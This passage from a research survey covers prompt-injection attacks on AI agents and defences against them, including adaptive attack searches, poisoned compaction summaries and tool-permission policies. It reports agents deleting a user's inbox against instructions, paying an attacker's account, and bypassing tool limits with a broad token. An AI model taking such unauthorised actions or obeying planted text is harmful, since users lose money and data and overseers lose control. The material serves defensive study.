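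Meta's own figures are better. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that PromptGuard 2 and a second model that audits the agent together reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Neither test covers a detector that only warns the agent. A warning probably protects less than a block, because the agent can ignore it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025, papers on many defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that the tests had been too easy. That October, they published the results of attacking twelve defences with knowledge of how each one worked. The twelve were spotlighting, repeating the user's task, StruQ, a later version of SecAlign for agents, four detectors, two methods that rely on a hidden check the attacker doesn't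 know about, and two defences against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output.

In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes some text, scores the defended system's response and uses the score to propose something better. For AgentDojo, they gave the program up to 800 attempts at each of 80 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal, taken from three of the four settings. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

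The table shows some of the AgentDojo results. "Fixed" is the success rate of a standard attack from the benchmark, and "adaptive" is the success rate of the automated search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
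| Repeated task | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against the later version of SecAlign, and the search raised that rate to 96%. The adaptive attack against StruQ succeeded in every case tested. Formatting hardly slowed the attacker. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 attempts with no defence and 14 with either spotlighting or the repeated task.

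Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the user's request can't have caused them, so MELON raises an alarm. Against Llama 3.3 70B with MELON, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

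Human contestants did better still, and collectively they beat every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The fixed attacks had made the defences look good partly because a standard attack uses more or less the same wording every time, so a defence can get a perfect score by stopping that wording. Also, many of the attacks on public lists were collected because they worked on older models, and developers use similar examples to tune their defences. Hines and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024. When they put a few examples of injections into the system prompt, attack success fell below 5%, but they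 distrusted the result because the examples so closely resembled the attacks in their test. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated optimisation, while most tests of defences still relied on hand-written templates.

The adaptive figures may not reflect the odds of a successful attack in everyday use. Someone who sends a malicious email doesn't normally get 800 attempts with a score after each one, and the search against the detectors also received the detector's confidence. But an attacker can buy a commercial agent and practise on it in private. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using their figures to rank the defences. Their description of spotlighting matches the delimiter form, which its inventors had advised against, and datamarking and encoding might have done better.

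They conclude that the prompting defences made no measurable difference. The GPT-5 Mini column doesn't fit that conclusion well, since spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. Perhaps a better-trained model makes more use of the markers. The drop might also be luck, because the searches varied a lot from run to run, and spotlighting gave GPT-5 Mini no clear advantage in the human contest.

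### Injection results in 2026

The models have changed a good deal since then, and some developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's cards show a large improvement. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

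These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an earlier model, against which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rise was slower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

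Results also depend on what the agent is doing. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

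TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that injections rarely succeeded against OpenAI's model when typed directly into a chat, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and credits new training techniques, though resisting a user's jailbreak is not the same as resisting an instruction planted in an email.

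Most of this resistance seems to come from training. In the AgentDojo table, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by 25 points with no added defence, while adding markers or a repeated request to Gemini lowered it by at most five. Nobody has published a breakdown that separates the effect of training from that of other safeguards for the models of late 2026. Anthropic credited both training and safeguards around the model for its improvement in the browser, where it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5 in its extension, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. It added that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

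The training has also become more demanding. StruQ and SecAlign trained models on planted instructions that a program had inserted in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that this kind of training failed in image recognition, where models became meaningfully robust only when developers kept generating new attacks against them during training. OpenAI now has an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that learns by trial and error against a group of defending models. In a copy of an earlier public contest, OpenAI found that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers broke it in 13%. This reverses the October 2025 result and suggests that an automated attacker may still easily break a model that has survived a human contest.

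According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI says that one class of injection found with an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says the model resists injections more than 97% of the time on several of its benchmarks for browsing and developer tools, which it considers saturated.

A score near zero on a fixed set of attacks shows that those attacks have stopped working, and if the score rises after an update, something has broken. A careless attacker who copies a known injection from the internet will probably fail too. But the score is less precise than it looks. Even if 129 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

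Attackers don't choose attacks at random, and no statistical correction can account for that. GPT-5 Mini, with no defence, had a perfect score against AgentDojo's fixed attack, but an adaptive search broke it in three-quarters of cases.

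## What happens to limits in long and summarised sessions

An agent that obeys a limit at the start of a session may not obey it at the end. After an hour's work, an instruction like "don't delete anything until I confirm" can be followed by a hundred thousand tokens of files, search results and replies. The model may give the instruction less weight as the text accumulates. If the context fills, the harness replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary, which may omit the limit. Researchers have better evidence for the problem with summaries, and attackers can exploit it.

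### Limits that fade

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested twelve models in scripted debugging sessions. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long incident report, which a program checked against the rules. In the main condition, the harness also loaded about 10,000 tokens of descriptions for 20 extra tools.

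Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. Failures rose with the amount of text in the context, and the number of turns had no measurable further effect.

This looks like the opposite of Mittal's result, in which prohibitions survived harder problems better than other instructions did, but that result concerns difficulty rather than session length. In a long session, a required phrase appears in each of the model's earlier replies, which may prompt the model to write it again. Obeying a prohibition adds no such reminder. The rates may also not apply to security rules, because developers train models not to leak passwords but don't train them to avoid bullet points. And the rules might have lasted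 longer in a system prompt, because the model read them from a file it opened with a tool, and the instruction hierarchy ranks such text lowest.

Refusals that come from training can shift too. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-5 kept refusing most of them. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, though the paper gives the final rate as 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. The rise for GPT-4.1-nano is hardly an improvement, since its score on harmless tasks halved. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, so these models seem to have been failing in general at these lengths. Random text is also a harsh test, and coherent text did less damage to GPT-4.1-nano.

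### Compaction and the deleted inbox

A model's context window is the most text it can read at once. When a session gets close to that size, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This process is called compaction, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever it discards does not reach the model in later steps.

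Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described the best-known failure in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, she says this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and started clearing out old email. She sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer.

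Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation comes from Yue herself and covers only part of what happened. The summary can't have dropped her messages telling the agent to stop, because she sent them after the compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reconstructed the case with the open model gpt-oss-120b and the compaction prompt from the incident. They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five ways of telling the agent to continue after compaction. No agent deleted anything before compaction, although the context had grown to 100,000 tokens. After compaction, agents deleted email without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. The deletions therefore had little to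 do with the instruction fading as the context grew.

The summary had also changed the task. In one session, a request for suggestions became a task to delete promotional and spam emails. This may be why repeating the original instruction right after compaction only reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

### What summaries leave out

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted limits into long conversations and checked whether summaries still contained them. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the limits. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Summaries of shorter conversations kept many more, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one dataset. Many of the long conversations were unrelated chats joined together, which could make an inserted limit look irrelevant to the model writing the summary. However, no method kept more than 28.6% of the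 limits that came from real bug reports.

Real sessions look better overall. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, but dropped 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6.2% of feature requests. The researchers suspect that a model writes down what it needs to continue the job, and it can continue without a prohibition. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature by reading the code it has already written, but not a prohibition that appeared only in the conversation.

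The losses build up because each new summary starts from the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the compaction prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out about half a rule on average and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.7.

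A developer could easily miss this. Compacting earlier and more often made no clear difference to the task scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, since the scores measure whether the program works. The study doesn't show that lost rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated started before the first compaction.

Other experiments do link losing a rule to breaking it. In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), seven models received a rule, did some routine work and then got a request that would break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Across five of the models, agents broke the rule in 38% of runs when the summary had dropped it and in none when the summary had kept it.

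The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke organisation-specific rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen asked for unusually short summaries, which exaggerates the problem. When summaries could run to 300 words, 88% of them kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of runs.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect more directly by controlling what the summary contained. Five models did ordinary office and technical work with simulated tools, and could always finish the task in a permitted way. No agent overstepped the limits when the summary kept them, but 87% of runs ended in an unauthorised action when the summary left them out. These results suggest that compaction is harmless if the limits survive, but they don't show how often compaction removes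 them.

An attacker can also plant text telling the summarising model to leave out a rule, which makes the rule less likely to survive. In Chen's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted the first version of this attack, but the most effective of six versions led to violations in 65% of runs.

### When the summary takes the user's place

Programs besides the agent sometimes rely on a summary. Some harnesses add an authoriser, which works out from the user's request which tool calls to allow and blocks the rest. Progent, one such authoriser, has a language model write the policy and ordinary code enforce it. The enforcement holds whatever the agent outputs, but the quality of the policy depends on the text the model writes it from. Progent takes that text from the position where it expects the user's message.

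Compaction can put a summary where an authoriser would look for the latest user message. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and in all 1,108 the summary took the place of the latest user message. The researchers generated Progent's policies separately, so this count shows where an authoriser would find the summary but doesn't measure how often an attack would work.

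They also had Progent write a new policy for every request, whereas its own integrations write one per session. The summary could not have affected a policy fixed at the first request, but agents under a fixed policy finished only 7 of the 60 second tasks, compared with 41 when each request got its own policy.

The clearest example concerns a rent payment:

1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
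2. The notice comes from an attacker. It contains no instruction to the agent, only a different account number, stated as a plain fact.
3. The agent reads the notice and answers. The session then compacts, and the summary records the notice's account next to the user's.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.
5. The authoriser reads the summary as if the user had written it. Nothing in its input reliably separates the account the user gave from the one in the notice, so it may write a policy that allows a payment to either.

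GPT-4o wrote 320 policies, and 290 of them (91%) allowed a payment to the attacker's account. GPT-5.5 also wrote 320, and 189 (59%) allowed it. When the same models worked from the user's own two messages, none of their policies allowed it, and all of GPT-5.5's authorised the payment to the landlord's real account. A bad policy doesn't always lead to a bad payment, because the agent still has to make the transfer. GPT-5.4-mini, working from the summary under these policies, paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

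The models writing the summaries recognised the attack reliably only when the notice contained an instruction to the agent. In those cases, they flagged it as suspicious in all 159 summaries that kept the account, and no policy then allowed the rent to be sent to that account. When the account appeared as plain data, they flagged it in only 30 of 319 summaries.

### A limit on what text can reveal

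Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Their result covers any system whose input gives no information about who wrote which words, beyond the words themselves. Consider one record in that input, such as the notice with its account number. The bound is

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

- p_L is the probability that the system allows a payment to the account in the record when a legitimate source, such as the landlord, wrote it.
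- p_A is the same probability when an attacker wrote the record.
- P_L and P_A, with capital letters, are probability distributions over everything the system reads. P_L describes how likely each possible text is when the record is legitimate, and P_A how likely it is when the record is forged.
- TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if genuine and forged records produce identical distributions of text, and 1 if a perfect judge could always tell them apart.

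The left-hand side is therefore how much more often the system accepts genuine records than forged ones. Suppose the distance is 0.1. The best possible judge, shown one text that is equally likely to be genuine or forged, would be right 55% of the time. If the system accepts 90% of genuine records, it must also accept at least 80% of forged ones.

The bound holds because the system's probability of allowing the payment depends only on the text. Averaging that probability over P_L gives p_L, and averaging it over P_A gives p_A. Since the probability always lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between P_L and P_A. Some system reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter bound holds for every case.

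A planted instruction is easy to flag because landlords don't normally write instructions to AI agents, so the distance from a genuine notice is large. A forged account number, however, can look exactly like a real one. The system could refuse every account number it finds in a document, but then it would refuse the genuine ones too. Many forgeries do contain mistakes, and a better model would catch more of them. The bound matters most against an attacker who has seen a real notice and copies it carefully.

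### Giving the authoriser the user's own words

The fix is to have the authoriser read only what the user wrote. The agent still reads the summary, which it needs to continue the task.

When a user's message arrives, the harness attaches a cryptographic tag computed from the message with a secret key. The agent can't access the key, so it can't forge a tag. At compaction, a trusted program copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete list in order. Before the authoriser writes a new policy, a gate checks every tag, the order and the number of messages. If anything is missing, altered or out of place, the authoriser gets no text and allows no tool calls. An attacker who tampers with the record can therefore stop the agent from working but can't add a payee. The checks take less than half a millisecond per request.

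Fei and colleagues re-ran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes with different inputs for the authoriser and the agent. A policy in the third column would let the attacker's call through if the agent made it.

| Authoriser read | Agent read | Policies that allowed the attacker's call | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| Newest request only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
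| User's messages through the gate | Summary as a user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages through the gate | User's messages only | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Request, no compaction | Full conversation | 8 | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded through the gate while the agent read the summary. One succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it had also worked without compaction. Moving the summary into a tool result, without any gate, did about as well in these episodes. The gate's advantage is clearer in the rent example, where an authoriser that read only the newest request, to pay the rent, didn't know the landlord's account and left the recipient open in every session.

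The gate also withstood eight attacks designed against it, including attempts to replay, reorder and omit messages. A simpler filter, which removes anything marked as a summary, matched the gate within a single running program but failed when records passed through a file the agent could edit.

The gate can't settle cases where the user relies on a document to identify the payee. If the user says "pay the account in the landlord's notice", the user's words don't contain an account number, and the bound applies again. This is why between two and six of the gate's 40 policies still allowed the attacker's call. An authoriser would have to verify the source of the notice, perhaps through a digital signature. The gate also treats text that users paste into their messages as their own words. The researchers tested the gate on replayed benchmark sessions but have not yet built it into a commercial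 agent.

### Keeping limits in force

The most reliable option is to store the limit outside the conversation and have software enforce it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) does this for a robot arm that must avoid an obstacle. Tools store the obstacle's position outside the context and check the planned route before the arm moves, so the limit doesn't have to stay in the context through hundreds of steps of text and images. This only works for limits that a program can check, such as a box-shaped region the arm must not enter.

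A written limit lasts longer if it is in a part of the context that the harness never summarises. Chen put the same rule in different places and then compacted the session. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in a preserved system message, but they rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool. A developer who knows a limit in advance should therefore put it in the system message, if the harness preserves that message. Yue's instruction was more vulnerable because a user typed it for one task.

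For limits like hers, the harness can save a copy and reinsert it after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations fell to zero in all seven models, and the copy added about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. Reinsertion worked less well against an attacker who pretended to be the operator and announced that the rule no longer applied, because the reinserted rule is still text and the model can follow the attacker's message instead. Violations then reached 17%, or 10% when a label stated that nothing in the conversation could override the rule.

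The harness also has to recognise a limit before it can save it. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that collects limits separately from the summary and appends them afterwards. It kept over 90% of them, and models complied in 93% to 96% of tests. Telling the summarising model to preserve limits helped less, with under 40% surviving in ordinary chats. Reinsertion may also help with fading, since Gamage reports that it restored compliance before any compaction. But it doesn't correct the rest of the summary. In the inbox experiment, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting email, and agents still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions.

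When a session is compacted earlier, each summary covers a shorter conversation and keeps more limits, but the session then needs more summaries, and each one can lose something. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

A harness can also split a long job into subtasks and give each one to a subagent with a fresh context. The main agent's context then grows more slowly and needs less compaction. There is only indirect evidence that this helps preserve limits. Limits survive better in short contexts, but Salle and colleagues didn't test subagents and list them as a question for future work. In the Claude Code sessions that Fei and colleagues examined, the main agent wrote the subagent's prompt, which the subagent received as a user message. If the main agent leaves out "don't delete anything until I confirm", the subagent doesn't receive that limit. It would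 be safer for the harness to copy the user's limits word for word into every subtask.

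## Limiting tools, arguments and credentials

An agent that has no tool for deleting email can't clear out an inbox, even if context compaction has removed the instruction not to. Withholding a tool is the simplest way to apply least privilege, but it doesn't work for actions the agent's job requires. An agent that pays bills needs a tool that moves money, and it is harder to let it make one payment and nothing else.

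### Four levels of access

Developers can limit an agent's access at four levels. For a customer-service agent that handles refunds, they could decide:

- Which tools it has. The agent might be able to look up orders and issue refunds, but not send email.
- Which arguments each tool accepts. The refund tool could accept only the current customer's order, and no more than the price paid.
- Which credential the tool uses. The key for the payment service could permit refunds but not transfers to new accounts.
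- How long the access lasts. The harness could withdraw the refund tool once the refund has gone through.

The harness enforces limits on tools and arguments, but the service receiving the request enforces the credential's limits, so a narrow credential still protects the service if an agent gets around the harness. At PocketOS, the agent bypassed whatever limits its tools had by using an overly broad token from a file to send a request directly to the hosting company.

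The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, describes some controls already in use. Standards for connecting agents to tools, such as the Model Context Protocol, let users allow or restrict tools for each task and grant one-time access to sensitive information. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. According to the brief, these controls depend on careful implementation because the protocol alone doesn't guarantee them.

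An agent is especially exposed to data theft if it can read private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One proposed rule for deciding which tools to withhold is never to give an agent all three abilities at once. An email assistant normally has all three, but its developer could restrict it to messages from trusted senders or let it write only to approved recipients.

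### Narrow tools and general ones

A narrow tool has limits built into its code. A refund tool, for example, can look up the order and reject any sum above the price paid. A shell takes a whole command as its argument, so the same tool can list files, delete them or send them to a stranger. A tool that sends raw API requests can do anything its credential permits. To limit a general tool by its arguments, the harness has to predict what a piece of code will do.

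Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, tried this with hand-written rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompt the user. They wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code and instructed an agent to write and run such code. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. The share was 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the risk.

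Simple checks missed some kinds of code almost entirely. They flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the side-channel category, which covers code that leaks secrets indirectly, for example through timing. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six to be false alarms.

Agents that operate a web browser have a similar problem, because their tools are often just clicks and keystrokes. Restricting where an agent may click does little to control what the click will do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website. These requests show, for example, whether the agent is posting a comment or deleting a project.

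### A policy for one payment

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program checks every tool call against a policy, a list of rules that each allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions. The conditions are written in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing valid data, and can require an exact value, set a limit or specify a pattern.

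Suppose a user writes, "Pay invoice 2291 from Northgate Printing. It's 480 euros, to account NP-7731." A simplified policy in this style would be:

```json
[
  {
    "effect": "allow",
    "tool": "send_payment",
    "conditions": {
      "recipient": {"const": "NP-7731"},
      "amount": {"const": 480},
      "reference": {"const": "2291"}
    }
  }
]
```

The table shows how this policy treats three payments with the correct reference, and how it would treat them without the condition on the amount.

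| Payment | Full policy | Without the amount condition |
|---|---|---|
| 480 euros to NP-7731 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 480 euros to ZK-1180 | Refused | Refused |
| 4,800 euros to NP-7731 | Refused | Allowed |

The looser policy stops a thief who substitutes an account number, but not an agent that misreads a decimal point.

Progent handles each call in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call and selects the rules for that tool.
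2. It applies any "forbid" rules first and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It then looks for an "allow" rule whose conditions all hold. If there is none, it blocks the call.
4. After blocking a call, it normally returns an error that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so that the agent can continue.

These steps don't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. But the rules don't limit how often the agent may make a call. The full policy would let the agent pay the invoice twice unless something withdrew the permission after the first payment.

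Users can run Progent as a proxy by redirecting the agent's connections through it, without changing the agent's code. The proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls don't pass through it. Developers can check those calls by adding Progent to the agent itself.

### Changing the policy during a task

Because writing a new policy by hand for each request would take too long, Progent can have a language model write one from the user's message and the list of tools before the agent reads any outside text. An organisation can add permanent rules that take priority over the generated policy.

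Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy can allow the agent only to find that email. The agent then finds that the list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires more tools. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict messages to that name.

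After a tool call, one request to the language model asks whether the policy might need to change, without showing it the result. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker may have written that result, so Progent checks the proposal before using it. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that the current policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the proposed policy P′ allows. Progent applies the change automatically only if

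A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, looks for a counterexample. Restricting Slack messages to one recipient passes this test. Adding a tool for sending email fails it, and the change then needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has completely deceived the model that writes the policies.

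With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. On Agent Security Bench, a similar benchmark with ten scenarios, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which lowered the rate to 2.5% without any updates.

The researchers measured the 1.0% figure while automatically approving every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the approval step. Refusing every expansion gave a slightly lower rate, and a careful reviewer reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed a decision. Three adaptive attacks, including an automated one, raised the success rate only marginally even with automatic approval.

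Results also depend on the model that writes the policies. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Progent on AgentDojo and found that attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time with GPT-4o and 9.4% with the weaker GPT-4o mini. They suspect that deciding when and how to rewrite a policy is too open-ended for a small model.

### Checking calls against a plan

DRIFT, the system Li and colleagues built, also limits the order of calls. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model plans the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of arguments for each call. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London and a planted instruction leads the agent to try to book one from London to New York, the call uses the expected tool but its arguments don't match the checklist.

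When the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT checks what the unexpected tool does and allows it if it only reads data. If the tool changes data or contacts someone else, a model judges whether the call still serves the user's request. If it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the tests. Before tool results enter the context, another model, the isolator, removes any instructions in them that conflict with the user's request.

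Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, with isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

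A fixed plan is safe but stops the agent from finishing many tasks. It did about as well as a flexible plan on tasks of one or two tool calls, but its success rate fell sharply on tasks of three or more. During a longer task, the agent is more likely to learn something that requires a different next step.

The full DRIFT system also worked with GPT-4o, reducing attack success from 51.7% to 1.7% with almost no change in utility. But Shi and colleagues object that its flexibility comes from models that an attacker may be able to deceive, with nothing to guarantee that permissions stay within their earlier limits. Two adaptive attacks on the isolator raised the success rate only to about 2%, though this test was much lighter than the searches by Nasr and colleagues.

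### Access that attack tests don't reveal

An attack success rate counts only calls that the agent made. If a policy would allow a transfer to a stranger but the agent never attempts one, the test records no problem. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this unused access in *Ajar* by checking whether each defence would allow calls that the agent hadn't made.

They started from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, each of which comes with a correct sequence of calls. At each point in the sequence, a program offered the defence calls that the task needed and others that it didn't, such as a payment to the wrong account. This produced 10,471 tests. Each unneeded call has a weight that depends on the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. The main score is

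leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed / weight of all the unneeded calls offered.

Suppose a defence faces ten harmless reads and one transfer, none of which the task needs. The reads have a combined weight of 10, and the transfer has a weight of 27. If the defence allows only the reads, its leakage is 10/37, or 27%. If it allows only the transfer, its leakage is 27/37, or 73%.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the share of necessary calls that each defence allowed, because a defence could prevent all leakage by blocking every call. The table shows their results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defences' decisions. The first two rows show reference policies built from the correct answers. "Open attacks" is the number of attacks in the benchmark for which a defence would allow every call the attacker needs.

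| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Open attacks | Tasks completed, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | not tested |
| Correct tools and arguments | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 | not tested |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% → 87.6% |
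| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4% → 89.0% |

Even a perfect list of allowed tools leaves a lot of access open if the tools' arguments aren't limited. The exact policy closed nearly all of this access while allowing most necessary calls, but it was written using the answers. Progent and AC4A both have a model write a policy for each task. They leave almost the same amount of access open, but the agent's task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Progent. Tight permissions therefore don't necessarily reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

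Auto mode's leakage is high partly because it is designed to block calls that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, rather than to limit the agent to what a task needs. If all unneeded calls were weighted equally, its leakage would be 54%.

Progent's leakage score of 10.3% counts each distinct call once, at the earliest point where the test offered it. When calls were scored at every point in the task, as they would be in use, leakage was only 3.4%, because Progent's policy narrows as the agent learns more. Without policy updates, leakage by the first measure rose from 10.3% to 16%, while the share of necessary calls allowed hardly changed. Updates therefore reduce leakage as well as allowing for unexpected steps.

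In one of the tasks, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which should become 1,200. Progent allowed that amount, but it still allowed the wrong amounts 0, 0.01 and 12,000 (sent as text). The user's message didn't state the new rent, and the policy didn't take it from the notice. Permission Assistant, in which a model judges each call separately, accepted 1,200 and refused the others.

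These scores are approximate. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest come from Ajar's rules, which count access to an unexpected tool as unneeded even when the tool provides a valid solution. The four defences between 8% and 11% are too close to rank reliably. The researchers also couldn't show that tighter permissions stopped more attacks, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their undefended agent.

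### Rules written by a language model

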